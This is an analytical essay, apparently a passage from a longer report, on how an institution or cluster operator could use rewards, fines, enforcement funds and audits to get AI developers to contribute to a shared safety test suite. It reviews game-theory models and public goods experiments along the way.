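The choice also depends on where the reward money comes from. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) assumes an outside budget. A regulator would have to raise that budget, perhaps through taxes that discourage useful activity. If raising 1 costs society 1.2, rewarding all five contributors lowers welfare by 0.5 every quarter, and penalties are better once everyone contributes.

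In a follow-up, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) derive the exact condition under which rewards do at least as well as penalties with the same effect on payoffs. With five players and an institution that spends 1 for every 10 it takes from free-riders, rewards are at least as good, by the paper's method of counting, if at least 55% of the money spent on them reaches the recipients. Counting fines as transfers raises that figure to 93%. Rewards therefore lose most of their advantage when fines are cheap to collect and the money is put to good use.

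The follow-up also concludes that the incentive that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to the gap between free-riders' and cooperators' payoffs. This is weak guidance for a lasting scheme, because the model adds up welfare only while some players cooperate and others free-ride. A larger reward ends that period sooner, which can lower the total even if everyone then cooperates and the reward wastes nothing. Han, Duong and Perc instead average welfare over the long run and find that it levels off as a reward of this kind gets larger.

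### Paying developers to join or to comply

An institution without legal powers can penalise only developers that have joined its scheme. If the test suite is open to everyone, a developer that stays out while the other four contribute gets 2 a quarter, compared with 1.5 if it joins and contributes. The institution therefore has to make joining worth at least another 0.5, and this money comes out of the same budget as enforcement.

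Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, study how to split such a budget. In their model, two firms can pay to join an agreement to adopt different technologies, and the firm that gets the more profitable one compensates the other. The institution spends part of its budget on rewarding firms that join and the rest on either rewarding those that keep the agreement or penalising those that break it.

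The best way to split the budget between getting firms to join the agreement and getting them to keep it depends on how tempting it is to break. In the first of two games, a firm always earns more from the profitable technology than from the alternative (2 rather than 1 if its rival also adopts it, and 5 rather than 0 if not). When the institution rewarded compliance, spending more of the budget on joining always reduced coordination. When it penalised breaches, spending about 20% on joining worked slightly better than spending none.

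In the second game, a firm whose rival adopts the profitable technology does better by choosing the other one (a payoff of 1 rather than 0.5), so the agreement is easier to keep. Rewards then kept coordination high unless more than 90% of the budget was spent on joining. Penalties worked best when about 60% was spent on joining.

According to the paper's abstract, rewards consistently do better than penalties, but its detailed results are more mixed. In the first game, penalties typically did better at moderate splits, raising the coordination rate by up to about 7.5 percentage points more than rewards did. In the second game, rewards did better by as much as 31 points, though penalties did better by up to 11 points in some cases.

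For the developers, this suggests spending more on enforcement when breaking the agreement gives a large advantage in the AI race, and more on getting developers to join when they would mostly comply anyway. The percentages won't transfer, because the model doesn't include a race and only two firms play at a time.

### What an operator can offer or withhold

A cluster operator has few reasons to pay developers in cash, since it controls things that they want.

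| Incentive | Cost to the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in the queue | Almost none | Worthless when there is no queue |
| Free computing credits | What others would have paid for the hours | May speed up the race |
| Early access to new tests | Little, but more people see the tests early | Worth little to a developer that isn't about to release a model |
| Fees | Checks and disputes | A developer may treat the fee as a price for free-riding |
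| Suspension | Lost income, if nobody else uses the hours | Weak against a developer with its own machines |

Credits for hours that would otherwise go unused can be worth far more to a developer than they cost the operator, so they are close to the case where larger rewards keep raising welfare.

Queue priority takes especially few resources. Suppose the operator serves contributors before free-riders and orders each group at random. If two of the other four developers contribute, the fifth's average position is second if it contributes and fourth if it doesn't. The difference is two places however many of the others contribute. If each place is worth more than 0.25, that difference is enough to deter free-riding, and the operator never has to decide when to switch from rewards to penalties. Priority also leaves total waiting time unchanged, at least if the developers' jobs are equally long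 and urgent.

Fees are easier to enforce if developers pay them in advance, because the operator doesn't have to pursue anyone for payment. If checks had a one-in-five chance of detecting free-riding, the operator could take a deposit of 2.5 from each developer and return it unless a check revealed free-riding. Contributors would normally lose only the interest on their deposits, but small developers might struggle to find the money.

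A developer, however rich, would ignore a fixed fine if it gained more by free-riding than the fine multiplied by its chance of having to pay. In the earlier example of a race for a prize of 1,000, free-riding gained a developer 20.5, so with a one-in-five chance of detection the fine would have to exceed 102.5. A rich developer with little to gain would still comply, but a rich developer may earn more from every week it saves, and a fine large enough to deter it could bankrupt a small one.

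Research on unequal players is of limited use here. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, simulated networks in which some players had many more partners than others. Giving larger rewards to well-connected cooperators worked best when the public good had a high multiplier. Whether well-connected free-riders should face larger penalties depended on how players compared payoffs, in total or per partner. The five developers all share the same suite, so they have the same number of partners but differ in wealth and in what they stand to gain.

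Setting fines as a percentage of a developer's spending on AI would help account for differences in size, though a large enough prize could still outweigh the fine. Suspension adjusts to some extent by itself, because a developer that gains a lot from the cluster loses a lot without it. Neither penalty helps much against a rich developer that can leave the scheme and train on its own machines. The operator would then need to control something the developer can't easily buy elsewhere, such as access to the evaluators, or have the support of a regulator with the power to delay the developer's next release.

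## What experiments with people found

In the calculations so far, developers choose whatever pays best or copy whoever earns most, but people in experiments often do neither. They contribute at their own expense, pay to punish strangers, and sometimes take revenge on whoever they think punished them. Most of these experiments tested peer incentives, so a designer of institutional incentives has to ask which results depend on who does the punishing.

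### One experiment in 360 versions

Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether punishment works, partly because each experiment usually varied only one or two features of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025). They recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of a public goods game, in groups of 2 to 20 and for 1 to 30 rounds. In each round, players received 20 coins, decided how many to put into a shared fund, and saw what everyone had contributed. In some versions they could also chat, reward each other or see what the others had earned.

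The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could pay to take coins away from each other, so comparing the two shows what punishment did in that setting. The first wave covered 320 versions, generally with one group each, and the second covered 40 new versions with 8 to 12 groups each.

To compare games with different stakes, Alsobay's team used a measure called normalised efficiency:

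(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributed) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributed − earnings if nobody contributed).

If nobody punishes or rewards, the score is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone does. Punishment lowers the score because players spend coins to punish others and lose coins when punished.

In the test-suite example, four contributors and one free-rider gain 6 in total out of a possible 7.5, an efficiency of 0.8. If one contributor gives up 0.5 to reduce the free-rider's gain by 1.5, the total drops to 4 and efficiency to 0.53. The group recovers this loss within two quarters if the free-rider contributes from then on, which adds 1.5 a quarter, but doesn't recover it if the free-rider's behavior stays the same.

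| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

People contributed more when they could punish each other, but on average the punishment cost more than the extra contributions were worth. (The efficiency loss in the second wave narrowly missed statistical significance.)

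The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the first wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster of similar games, a loss of 44%, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in another, a gain of 43%. The extremes in the second wave were a loss of 44% and a gain of 29%. These figures probably exaggerate the true range, because they are the best and worst of 20 noisy estimates. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences in the effect.

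Those differences were still large enough to predict. A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained 53% of the variation in how efficient groups with punishment were in the second wave. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5%. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. This is a reason for designers to be wary of expert opinion, including their own, about whether developers would gain from being able to punish each other.

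### What made punishment work

To find out which features mattered, the researchers scrambled the data on one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on groups with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players could chat | 60% | Chat helped consistently |
| Whether coins started in the shared fund or in players' own accounts | 18% | Depended on whether players could contribute part of their coins |
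| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games helped only if players could chat |
| Whether players could reward each other | 4.6% | Rewards helped consistently |

Communication had a striking lead over the other factors, but some of that lead may have little to do with punishment. The model predicted how well groups with punishment did, given how well a matching group without it had done. In the first wave, that comparison usually rested on a single group, which is a poor measure of how cooperative a setting is. The estimated benefit of combining chat with punishment may therefore include some of chat's general benefit to cooperation. This hardly matters to a body deciding whether to let developers talk, since it would want both benefits.

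Putting the coins in the shared fund at the start made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. A cluster operator could try the better combination by reserving part of each developer's hours for shared testing and letting the developer take back any number of those hours.

Longer games with chat did less to improve the results of punishment when players could see each other's earnings and punishments. Perhaps players lost heart when they saw free-riders earning more, or feared retaliation. But players could see individual contributions in every version, so the experiment is not evidence for hiding them. An institution could publish what each developer contributed while being more cautious about publishing who gained most.

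The amount that a punisher could take from someone for each coin spent made almost no difference to the predictions. The size of an institution's fine may still matter. In these games, several players could punish the same person and each chose how much to spend, so the total loss could be large even when each coin took little. A developer facing a fixed fine from an institution, however, can compare it directly with what it would gain by free-riding.

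### Agreements with and without fines

Talk also worked better than fines in older experiments on common-pool resources. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without fines, fines without agreements, and the two combined. Eight players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return fell as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, but self-interested players would put in 64 and get only about 40% of the possible gain from it.

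In the fining experiments, a player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. The table shows results from these and closely related experiments by the same group, all with 25 tokens per player.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Fines only | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
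| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | 62% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

When players could neither talk nor fine each other, they would have done slightly better by ignoring the shared resource altogether. Fines alone reduced overuse but cost as much as they saved. Some players who had been fined retaliated against people who had taken little from the resource, apparently guessing that those people had fined them.

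Discussion worked even though nobody enforced the promises and players saw only the group's total use. Players broke their agreements 13% of the time. Groups that held one discussion and then used fines earned slightly more, after costs, than groups that held one before every round.

Groups did best when experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of six groups agreed on both a limit and a schedule of fines. They achieved 93% of the possible gain and broke the agreement only 4% of the time, while the other two groups achieved 56%. Groups that can agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with, so the rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

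Later work casts more doubt on fines than on talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that non-binding agreements raised cooperation in a similar game, but peer punishment did not, with or without agreements. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that researchers at Arizona State and Indiana, including Elinor Ostrom, drew a similar conclusion from a computer game in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens.

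These results suggest that the five developers should meet before the first penalty and agree on how much each will contribute, what counts as a useless test and how large the fines will be. The institution should also let them meet again when circumstances change.

### When people punish contributors

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the ten-round experiment in 16 cities both with and without punishment, with 1,120 students in groups of four. Contributions declined without punishment. In the version with punishment, a player could give up one token to make another member of the group lose three, and that member didn't learn who was responsible.

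Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29% of players' tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. The range was much narrower without punishment, at roughly 25% to 58%.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In some cities, players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as they punished free-riders. Players contributed less in cities with more of this punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Overall, punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Revenge seems to explain part of the punishment of contributors, since players who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to spend more on it. Punishment of contributors was also harsher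 in countries where the rule of law and norms against things like tax evasion were weaker.

Herrmann and colleagues see this as one more reason why modern states don't leave punishment to private individuals. A working paper by the economist Fehr offers some experimental support, reporting that punishment of contributors almost disappeared when judges, rather than the players, decided whom to punish.

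The clearest advantage of an institution over peer punishment is that it can prevent revenge. If the operator can penalise only developers whose contributions fall short, and its checks are accurate, developers can't use penalties to retaliate. However, if it acts on complaints from rivals, a penalised developer could retaliate by reporting everyone else. The operator would need to verify complaints before acting on them, and could charge developers for baseless ones.

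### Paying for an enforcer

People may want an enforcer but not want to pay for one. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave groups of five a choice between punishing free-riders themselves and funding a "police" to do it for them. In each round, players could put €0.50 into a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out, or sit out for a guaranteed €0.40.

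Punishing a free-rider personally cost €0.50 and took €1 from the target. Funding the police also cost €0.50, but players had to pay before they knew whether anyone would free-ride. Each free-rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid.

Few groups relied much on the police when players could contribute to the fund without paying for enforcement. After ten rounds, the experimenters changed the rules so that players who did this, known as second-order free-riders, received the same punishment as ordinary free-riders. In the eight groups that could use both the police and personal punishment, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and personal punishment almost vanished.

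Players earned less as a result. In groups that had only the police, average earnings fell by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings. If all five players contributed, each would earn €1.05 when nobody paid for enforcement, but only €0.55 when all five also paid for the police.

Most of that spending was unnecessary. In the five-player game, a free-rider gained only €0.19, so the €1 penalty funded by a single payer was more than enough. If the five players had shared that one payment, each would have spent €0.10 and earned €0.95.

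A scheme for developers should therefore charge a compulsory enforcement fee, but base it on the cost of enforcement. In the earlier example, checking one developer in five costs 0.4 a quarter, or 0.08 per member, which is small compared with the 1.5 each gains from the suite. A developer that contributed tests but refused to pay the fee would lose access, as a free-rider would.

### Would developers join?

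In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions. Each round, 12 players chose between two communities, only one of which let members punish or reward each other. In the first round, 37% chose the community with sanctions, but 93% did in the thirtieth and last. In that round, its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community.

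That experiment had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five laboratories, the result met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the members' higher earnings weren't statistically significant. The initial reluctance to join didn't replicate, since more than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round.

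Members earned less at first, though. Before the fifth round of the original experiment, they earned 36.7 tokens a round, compared with 42.6 in the other community. Afterwards, they earned 47.1, compared with 41.4. One or two quarters may therefore be too early for a body to ask developers to judge its scheme. It might do better to cover some of members' early losses and publish their results as they improve.

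This result depends on each community having its own fund, so that people who avoided sanctions also gave up what the members produced. A cluster operator can likewise exclude non-members. But if a test suite is open to everyone, a developer earns more by staying outside while the others contribute, so it has no reason to accept sanctions as the players who moved did.

### Rewards between players and from outside

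*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) found that rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did, and left people better off. The experiment put 192 people into groups of four that stayed together for 50 rounds. Depending on the version, players could reward particular members after each contribution, punish them, or choose between the two. Control groups had neither option, and only their contributions declined.

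Rewards raised total earnings because they were worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Among groups that could both reward and punish, those that rewarded good contributors more often also contributed more, but punishing low contributors more often made no clear difference. This comparison covers only 11 groups, and the groups that rewarded more often may have differed in other ways.

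Earlier experiments had mostly found rewards ineffective, but their players often couldn't tell from one round to the next who had treated them well. Developers would know this, so Rand and colleagues' setting matches their situation more closely. An operator could encourage this kind of exchange by letting developers lend each other spare computing time or staff, which would be worth more to the borrower than to the lender. Cash from a regulator wouldn't have this advantage, because it is worth no more to the developer than to the regulator.

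Players who can talk can also agree to exploit rewards. In one of Alsobay and colleagues' games, 15 players used the chat to agree to spend all their coins on rewarding each other every round. Under the rules, this earned them so much more than contributing fully would have that the researchers excluded the game as an outlier. If developers could earn free computing credits by vouching for each other's tests, a similar agreement would use up the operator's budget without producing any useful tests.

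Fewer of these experiments test incentives from outside the group. In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied 280 students and found that cooperation rose greatly when a third party used rewards and penalties together. In *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016) report that institutional rewards and penalties both curb free-riding, but penalties curb it more.

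They also found that, on average, people didn't react to the particular rewards and penalties they received. Self-interest and other players' behaviour were enough to explain how contributions changed. If developers behave like these players, penalising a developer may change its conduct less than showing it that the other four are contributing, so an institution should publish compliance as well as breaches.

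### From students to companies

Nearly all these participants were students or online workers playing for small sums. A company has shareholders, lawyers and several layers of approval, and its managers may feel little of the shame or anger that seems to drive behaviour in the laboratory. It may also be competing for a prize worth far more than any fine. Even among students, punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston but had no effect in Muscat, so there is little reason to expect a precise result to hold for five AI companies.

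Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but argues that ethnographic and historical evidence doesn't support the same claim about real communities. The institutions that people develop for themselves typically rely on less burdensome methods, such as making sure that the same people keep dealing with each other.

The best reason to think these findings apply to companies is that some of them don't depend on shame or anger. People paid for an enforcer when refusing became expensive, and moved to a community with sanctions after its members began to earn more. Companies should respond to such incentives at least as readily as students do. It is harder to argue that talk would work among companies, because a promise means nothing to a purely selfish player in a game with a known last round. But when dealings have no fixed end, many different agreements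 can hold, and even selfish companies need to talk to settle on a good one. Rival firms can sustain an agreement when it suits them, as the American rail cartel did in the 1880s.

This reply supports the direction of those results but not their size. It also doesn't show whether companies would punish contributors out of spite or keep promises that had become expensive.

An operator could learn more by copying the paired design and comparing similar quarters with and without penalties. But it would have only one group of five, and each quarter would affect the next, so several years of data might still be inconclusive. For a computing queue, it could reasonably start with regular meetings and published contributions, and add penalties if those weren't enough. It can't do this with a secret test set, because every question could leak in a single quarter without penalties.

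## Allowing for strategies beyond contributing and free-riding

A developer facing a penalty could contribute in part or leave, but it could also reward or punish its rivals directly or try to win over whoever enforces the rules.

| What a developer can do | What goes wrong | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in part | A fine only for contributing nothing is easy to avoid | A charge for each missing unit, if shortfalls are easy to see |
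| Leave | A developer won't pay a fine larger than its loss from leaving | Moderate penalties, if leaving also means losing the resource |
| Report rivals | Each developer waits for another to do it | Penalties on free-riders, once someone reports them |
| Help those who comply | Free-riders can help each other too | Rewards that only contributors can get |
| Retaliate against those who report | Developers stop reporting | Penalties based on the institution's own checks |
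| Influence the enforcer | Larger fines can lead to fewer checks or larger bribes | Penalties, if auditors lose money when they miss free-riding |

Partial compliance is the easiest strategy to deal with. Suppose the fine of 0.6 in the test-suite example applies only to developers that contribute nothing. A developer that contributes a tenth of a unit avoids the fine and still saves 0.45. A fine of 0.6 per missing unit removes the incentive to do this, because a developer saves only 0.5 for each unit it holds back.

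Small shortfalls may be harder to spot, though. If an operator always notices a missing unit but notices a missing tenth only one time in ten, a developer does best under the proportional charge by holding back about 42% of its unit. Raising the charge to 2.5 per unit would cut this to 10%, but no proportional charge would eliminate withholding entirely. A flat fine of 0.6 for any shortfall would eliminate it, but a developer that fell slightly short by mistake would face the same fine as one that contributed nothing.

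### When developers can punish and reward each other

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, model a population with four types of player. Plain cooperators and defectors do nothing beyond cooperating or defecting. Peer punishers cooperate and pay a cost ε to take δ from each defector they meet. Peer rewarders cooperate and pay ε to give δ to each player who cooperates with them. These are the payoffs to the player named on the left:

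| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector | Meets a punisher | Meets a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R | S | R | R + δ |
| Defector | T | P | T − δ | T |
| Peer punisher | R | S − ε | R | R + δ |
| Peer rewarder | R − ε | S | R − ε | R − ε + δ |

In the main simulations, R is 3, S is 0, T is 5 and P is 1. A player therefore gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating, and a peer incentive has to be larger than 2 to outweigh that gain. This helps explain why, with ε at 0.6, cooperation died out when δ was 0.4 or 1, whatever the institution did. Some cooperation survived when δ was 3.

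The institution could add 1 to the payoffs of the types it chose to reward, or subtract 1 from those it chose to penalise.

| Policy | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Reward punishers and rewarders | Highest of the reward policies |
| Reward plain cooperators | About the same as with no institution |
| Penalise defectors | Highest of the penalty policies |
| Penalise punishers, or both punishers and rewarders | Close to zero, and lower than with no institution |

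Rewarding the peer enforcers also raised welfare. Punishers did more for cooperation and rewarders did more for welfare. A reward takes 0.6 from the giver and gives the recipient 3, which adds 2.4 to total welfare, while a punishment of the same size takes 0.6 from the punisher and 3 from the target, which removes 3.6. The paper is inconsistent about rewarding punishers alone. It lists this among the best policies when δ is 3, but elsewhere describes it as particularly ineffective because it leaves punishers coexisting with defectors.

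Subsidising plain cooperators does little, partly because the subsidy not only helps them against defectors but also puts them ahead of punishers and rewarders. Players then stop punishing and rewarding, so defectors have less to fear. Penalising defectors helps all three cooperating types equally.

The size of the subsidy matters too. In another part of the paper, players meet at random, and a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator would against a plain cooperator or a defector. A subsidy of 1 cancels this advantage, so in a population of only cooperators and defectors, nobody gains by switching and any mix of the two can persist. Adding punishers and rewarders would break the tie, as would raising the subsidy to 1.1. In the main simulations, a subsidy of 1 still leaves a defector 1 ahead when it meets a cooperator. The finding that subsidies do little may therefore not apply to subsidies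 above 2.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the subsidy for plain cooperators as no better than having no institution, and the penalty on the other three types as much better. This is puzzling because players in these simulations respond only to differences in payoffs, so adding 1 for plain cooperators should have the same effect on cooperation as subtracting 1 from everyone else.

The model also differs greatly from a group of five developers. The main simulations place 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each plays only with its four nearest neighbours. Each encounter is a one-shot game, so players can't withdraw cooperation from a partner who cheated them last time. Defectors persisted in every outcome, and even the best penalty policy left fewer than a quarter of players cooperating when ε was 0.6 and δ was 3. The most useful lesson for a designer is to avoid penalising developers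 for enforcing the rules, as a scheme would if it treated refusing to work with a free-rider as a breach.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

A developer that reports a free-rider provides a public good. If the report leads the free-rider to contribute from the next quarter on, the reporter gains 0.5 a quarter, which is worth about 3.7 at a discount factor of 0.88. But the other three contributors gain just as much without the trouble of reporting, so each contributor would rather someone else did it. The risk of retaliation makes reporting even less attractive, and anonymity offers little protection when the free-rider has only four suspects.

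These second-order free-riders are especially hard to detect when enforcement is working. If everyone contributes, nobody has to punish anyone, so a developer that would refuse to punish looks the same as one that would punish. Developers that would refuse can then become more common without anyone noticing, until free-riding is safe again.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) shows how a fund that players pay into in advance, like the "police" in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, can solve this problem. Players who haven't paid into the fund are obvious even when everyone contributes to the public good, so the fund can fine them too.

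In one numerical example, each member of a group of five earns 2 if everyone contributes, or 1.3 if everyone also pays 0.7 into a punishment fund. Each payment adds 0.7 to the fine on anyone the fund punishes. If the fund punishes only players who don't contribute, a player who contributes but doesn't pay into the fund earns 2, so people stop paying. If the fund also punishes those who don't pay, the other four members' payments produce a fine of 2.8, which leaves that player with −0.8.

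Sigmund and colleagues found that players who pay into the punishment fund eventually dominate if the fund punishes those who don't pay into it, and that peer punishers dominate if it doesn't. The fund is more stable, but players pay for it even when there is nobody to punish. In their model, free-riding prevails under both kinds of enforcement unless players can stay out of the game.

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, show that the freedom to stay out isn't necessary if players can see whether a fund exists before they decide to contribute. They allowed all 65 possible strategies, including paying for a fund that punishes contributors. The population settled into a mix of players who pay for a fund against free-riders and opportunists who contribute only when they see one. The share of opportunists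 is

(cost of paying ÷ net gain when everyone contributes)^(1/(n − 1)),

where n is the size of the group. With a cost of 0.7, a gain of 2 and groups of five, this is 77%. The other 23% of players are enough to give 73% of groups a fund.

A minority of payers is enough here because a single payer can establish a fund. The five developers could do something similar by collecting enforcement fees before each quarter and announcing that the money is in place. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) also finds that visible spending on enforcement can be crucial, because it acts as a signal before anyone has free-ridden.

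Starting a punishment fund can still be hard, because in very large populations a few payers can't afford to punish everyone else. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) solves this with a second fund that rewards contributors and gives a bonus to those who pay for punishment. Once punishment is established, the reward fund disappears. A regulator could play the reward fund's role by matching the first developers' enforcement fees for a few quarters.

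### When developers can stay out

Being able to leave limits what an institution can demand, but it can also make cooperation easier to start. Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, studied an institution that sets aside a fixed amount per member and divides the total equally among free-riders as penalties. Contributing costs 1, taking part requires a smaller entrance fee, and people who stay out get nothing. For groups of five, the results are:

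| Penalty budget per member | Everyone must take part | Players can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Free-riding | No lasting cooperation |
| 0.2 to 1 | Depends on how many cooperate at the start | Full cooperation eventually |
| Above 1 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

As in Chen and colleagues' model of a fixed budget, a small amount spent on penalties can keep everyone contributing but can't get them to start. If players can leave, they abandon a group of free-riders because they are paying the entrance fee for nothing. Cooperation can then start again among those who have left. The option to stay out therefore saves the institution from having to penalise everyone at once, but the penalty that a lone free-rider must face is still 1 (0.2 from each of five members).

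If all five developers were free-riding, closing the test suite and letting them rejoin only as contributors might therefore get them to contribute when fines from a small budget couldn't. This would work only if developers outside the scheme had no access to the suite.

Sasaki finds that letting members leave doesn't help in the same way when the institution uses rewards. Full cooperation still requires a budget of more than 1 per member. In his example, with an entrance fee of 0.5 and contributions multiplied by 3, a reward budget of between 0.20 and about 0.28 per member supports some cooperation if everyone has to take part, but if members are free to leave, they all do.

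In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013), rewards raised cooperation more than punishment did when participants could leave, in contrast to Sasaki's model. Punishment had the stronger effect when they couldn't leave. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that voluntary participation and rewards together led people to expect better behaviour from others. Five developers deciding whether to join may form such expectations too, so a designer shouldn't rule out rewards because of Sasaki's model alone.

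### When free-riders help each other

Models usually assume that peer rewards go to contributors, but free-riders can also reward each other. Suppose developers lend each other spare computing time, and belonging to a lending club of two or more is worth 0.6 a quarter. If all five contribute and lend only to contributors, a lone free-rider gains 0.5 by not contributing but loses the 0.6 from the club, so nobody free-rides. If all five free-ride and lend only to free-riders, a lone contributor loses both amounts, 1.1 in total. Peer rewards can therefore either sustain cooperation or prevent it from starting, depending on which group shares them.

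Even the contributors' club is fragile, because two developers could stop contributing at the same time, lend to each other and be no worse off than before. Each of the other three would then gain 0.5 by joining them.

Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, simulated contributors and free-riders who could both run clubs of this kind. In a freely mixing population that started evenly split, the free-riders always won if a contributor's own share of the benefit was less than its contribution, however large the club rewards were. On a lattice, where players form clusters, larger rewards favoured contributors because clusters of contributors produce a public good in addition to the rewards that both kinds of cluster produce.

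dos Santos and Peña (2017), in *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, doubt that this result is general. They considered a wider range of population structures and let players contribute with any probability instead of always or never. Larger rewards made cooperation easier to maintain but harder to start, and population structure alone wasn't enough to prevent free-riders' rewards from undermining it. The freely mixing case is closer to five developers that all share one suite. They have no separate neighbourhoods in which contributors could gather, so an operator would do better to run the lending itself and restrict it to contributors.

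Being able to see how others give rewards may also help. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* presents a model of reputation in which players can reward cooperators, defectors, everyone or nobody. In this model, rewarding cooperators becomes established if players can learn about each other's habits, and rewarding defectors is usually a losing strategy.

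*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that when Rand and Nowak let players punish anyone, including contributors, punishment no longer raised cooperation. In García and Traulsen's simulations, adding a fund that punishes contributors reduced cooperation when players couldn't see which funds existed. When players could see the funds, one that punished contributors couldn't become established among payers and opportunists.

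The harm from antisocial punishment also depends on what the group is producing. Fatas and Mateu (2015, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*) studied it in southern Europe, where earlier experiments had found a lot of it. It damaged cooperation in an ordinary public goods game, but sanctions still worked well in a game where the lowest contribution determined what everyone got. A test suite in which each developer covers a different danger might be closer to the second game, since one missing part could leave all of them exposed.

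### When the auditor is lax

Institutions often depend on others to do the checking, and those checkers have incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private auditors that governments license to check AI companies. It adds these auditors to the race model of Han and colleagues, in which unsafe companies move faster but risk disaster.

An auditor first chooses whether to be diligent or lax. Diligence costs 1 and gives the auditor a 60% chance of detecting unsafe work, while a lax auditor detects nothing. The companies see this choice before making their own. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors 1.2 per company. A bounty pays only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back when an auditor misses unsafe work.

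| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because diligent auditors deter the conduct they are paid to catch. A bounty above about 1.67 would reward diligence while companies were always unsafe, but once the companies adapted, auditors would have nothing left to catch and would become lax. Companies would then become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty may tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations. Developers would face the same temptation if an operator paid them to report each other.

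The vigilant incentive works when companies respond to the auditor's diligence and the payment is larger than the extra cost of being diligent. But if companies become safe out of habit, a lax auditor earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2, so auditors' standards can slip until companies notice. Larger payments encourage diligence but can lead to over-regulation, which Bova and colleagues regard as a minor concern when the public would bear much of the harm.

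The government also has to discover what the auditors missed, which it always does in the model. If it rechecked only one audit in ten, a lax auditor paid 1.2 would expect to lose just 0.12, far less than the 1 it saved. The auditor would need to have more than 10 at stake, perhaps through a deposit or a long contract.

Developers don't always know how diligent an auditor will be before they act. Suppose a developer gains 0.5 by free-riding and is fined 2.5 if an auditor checks it. A check costs the auditor 0.4, and the auditor earns a bonus of 2 for each free-rider it catches. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the auditor checks only if free-riding is likely enough and the developer free-rides only if a check is unlikely enough. In equilibrium, the auditor checks and the developer free-rides 20% of the time each.

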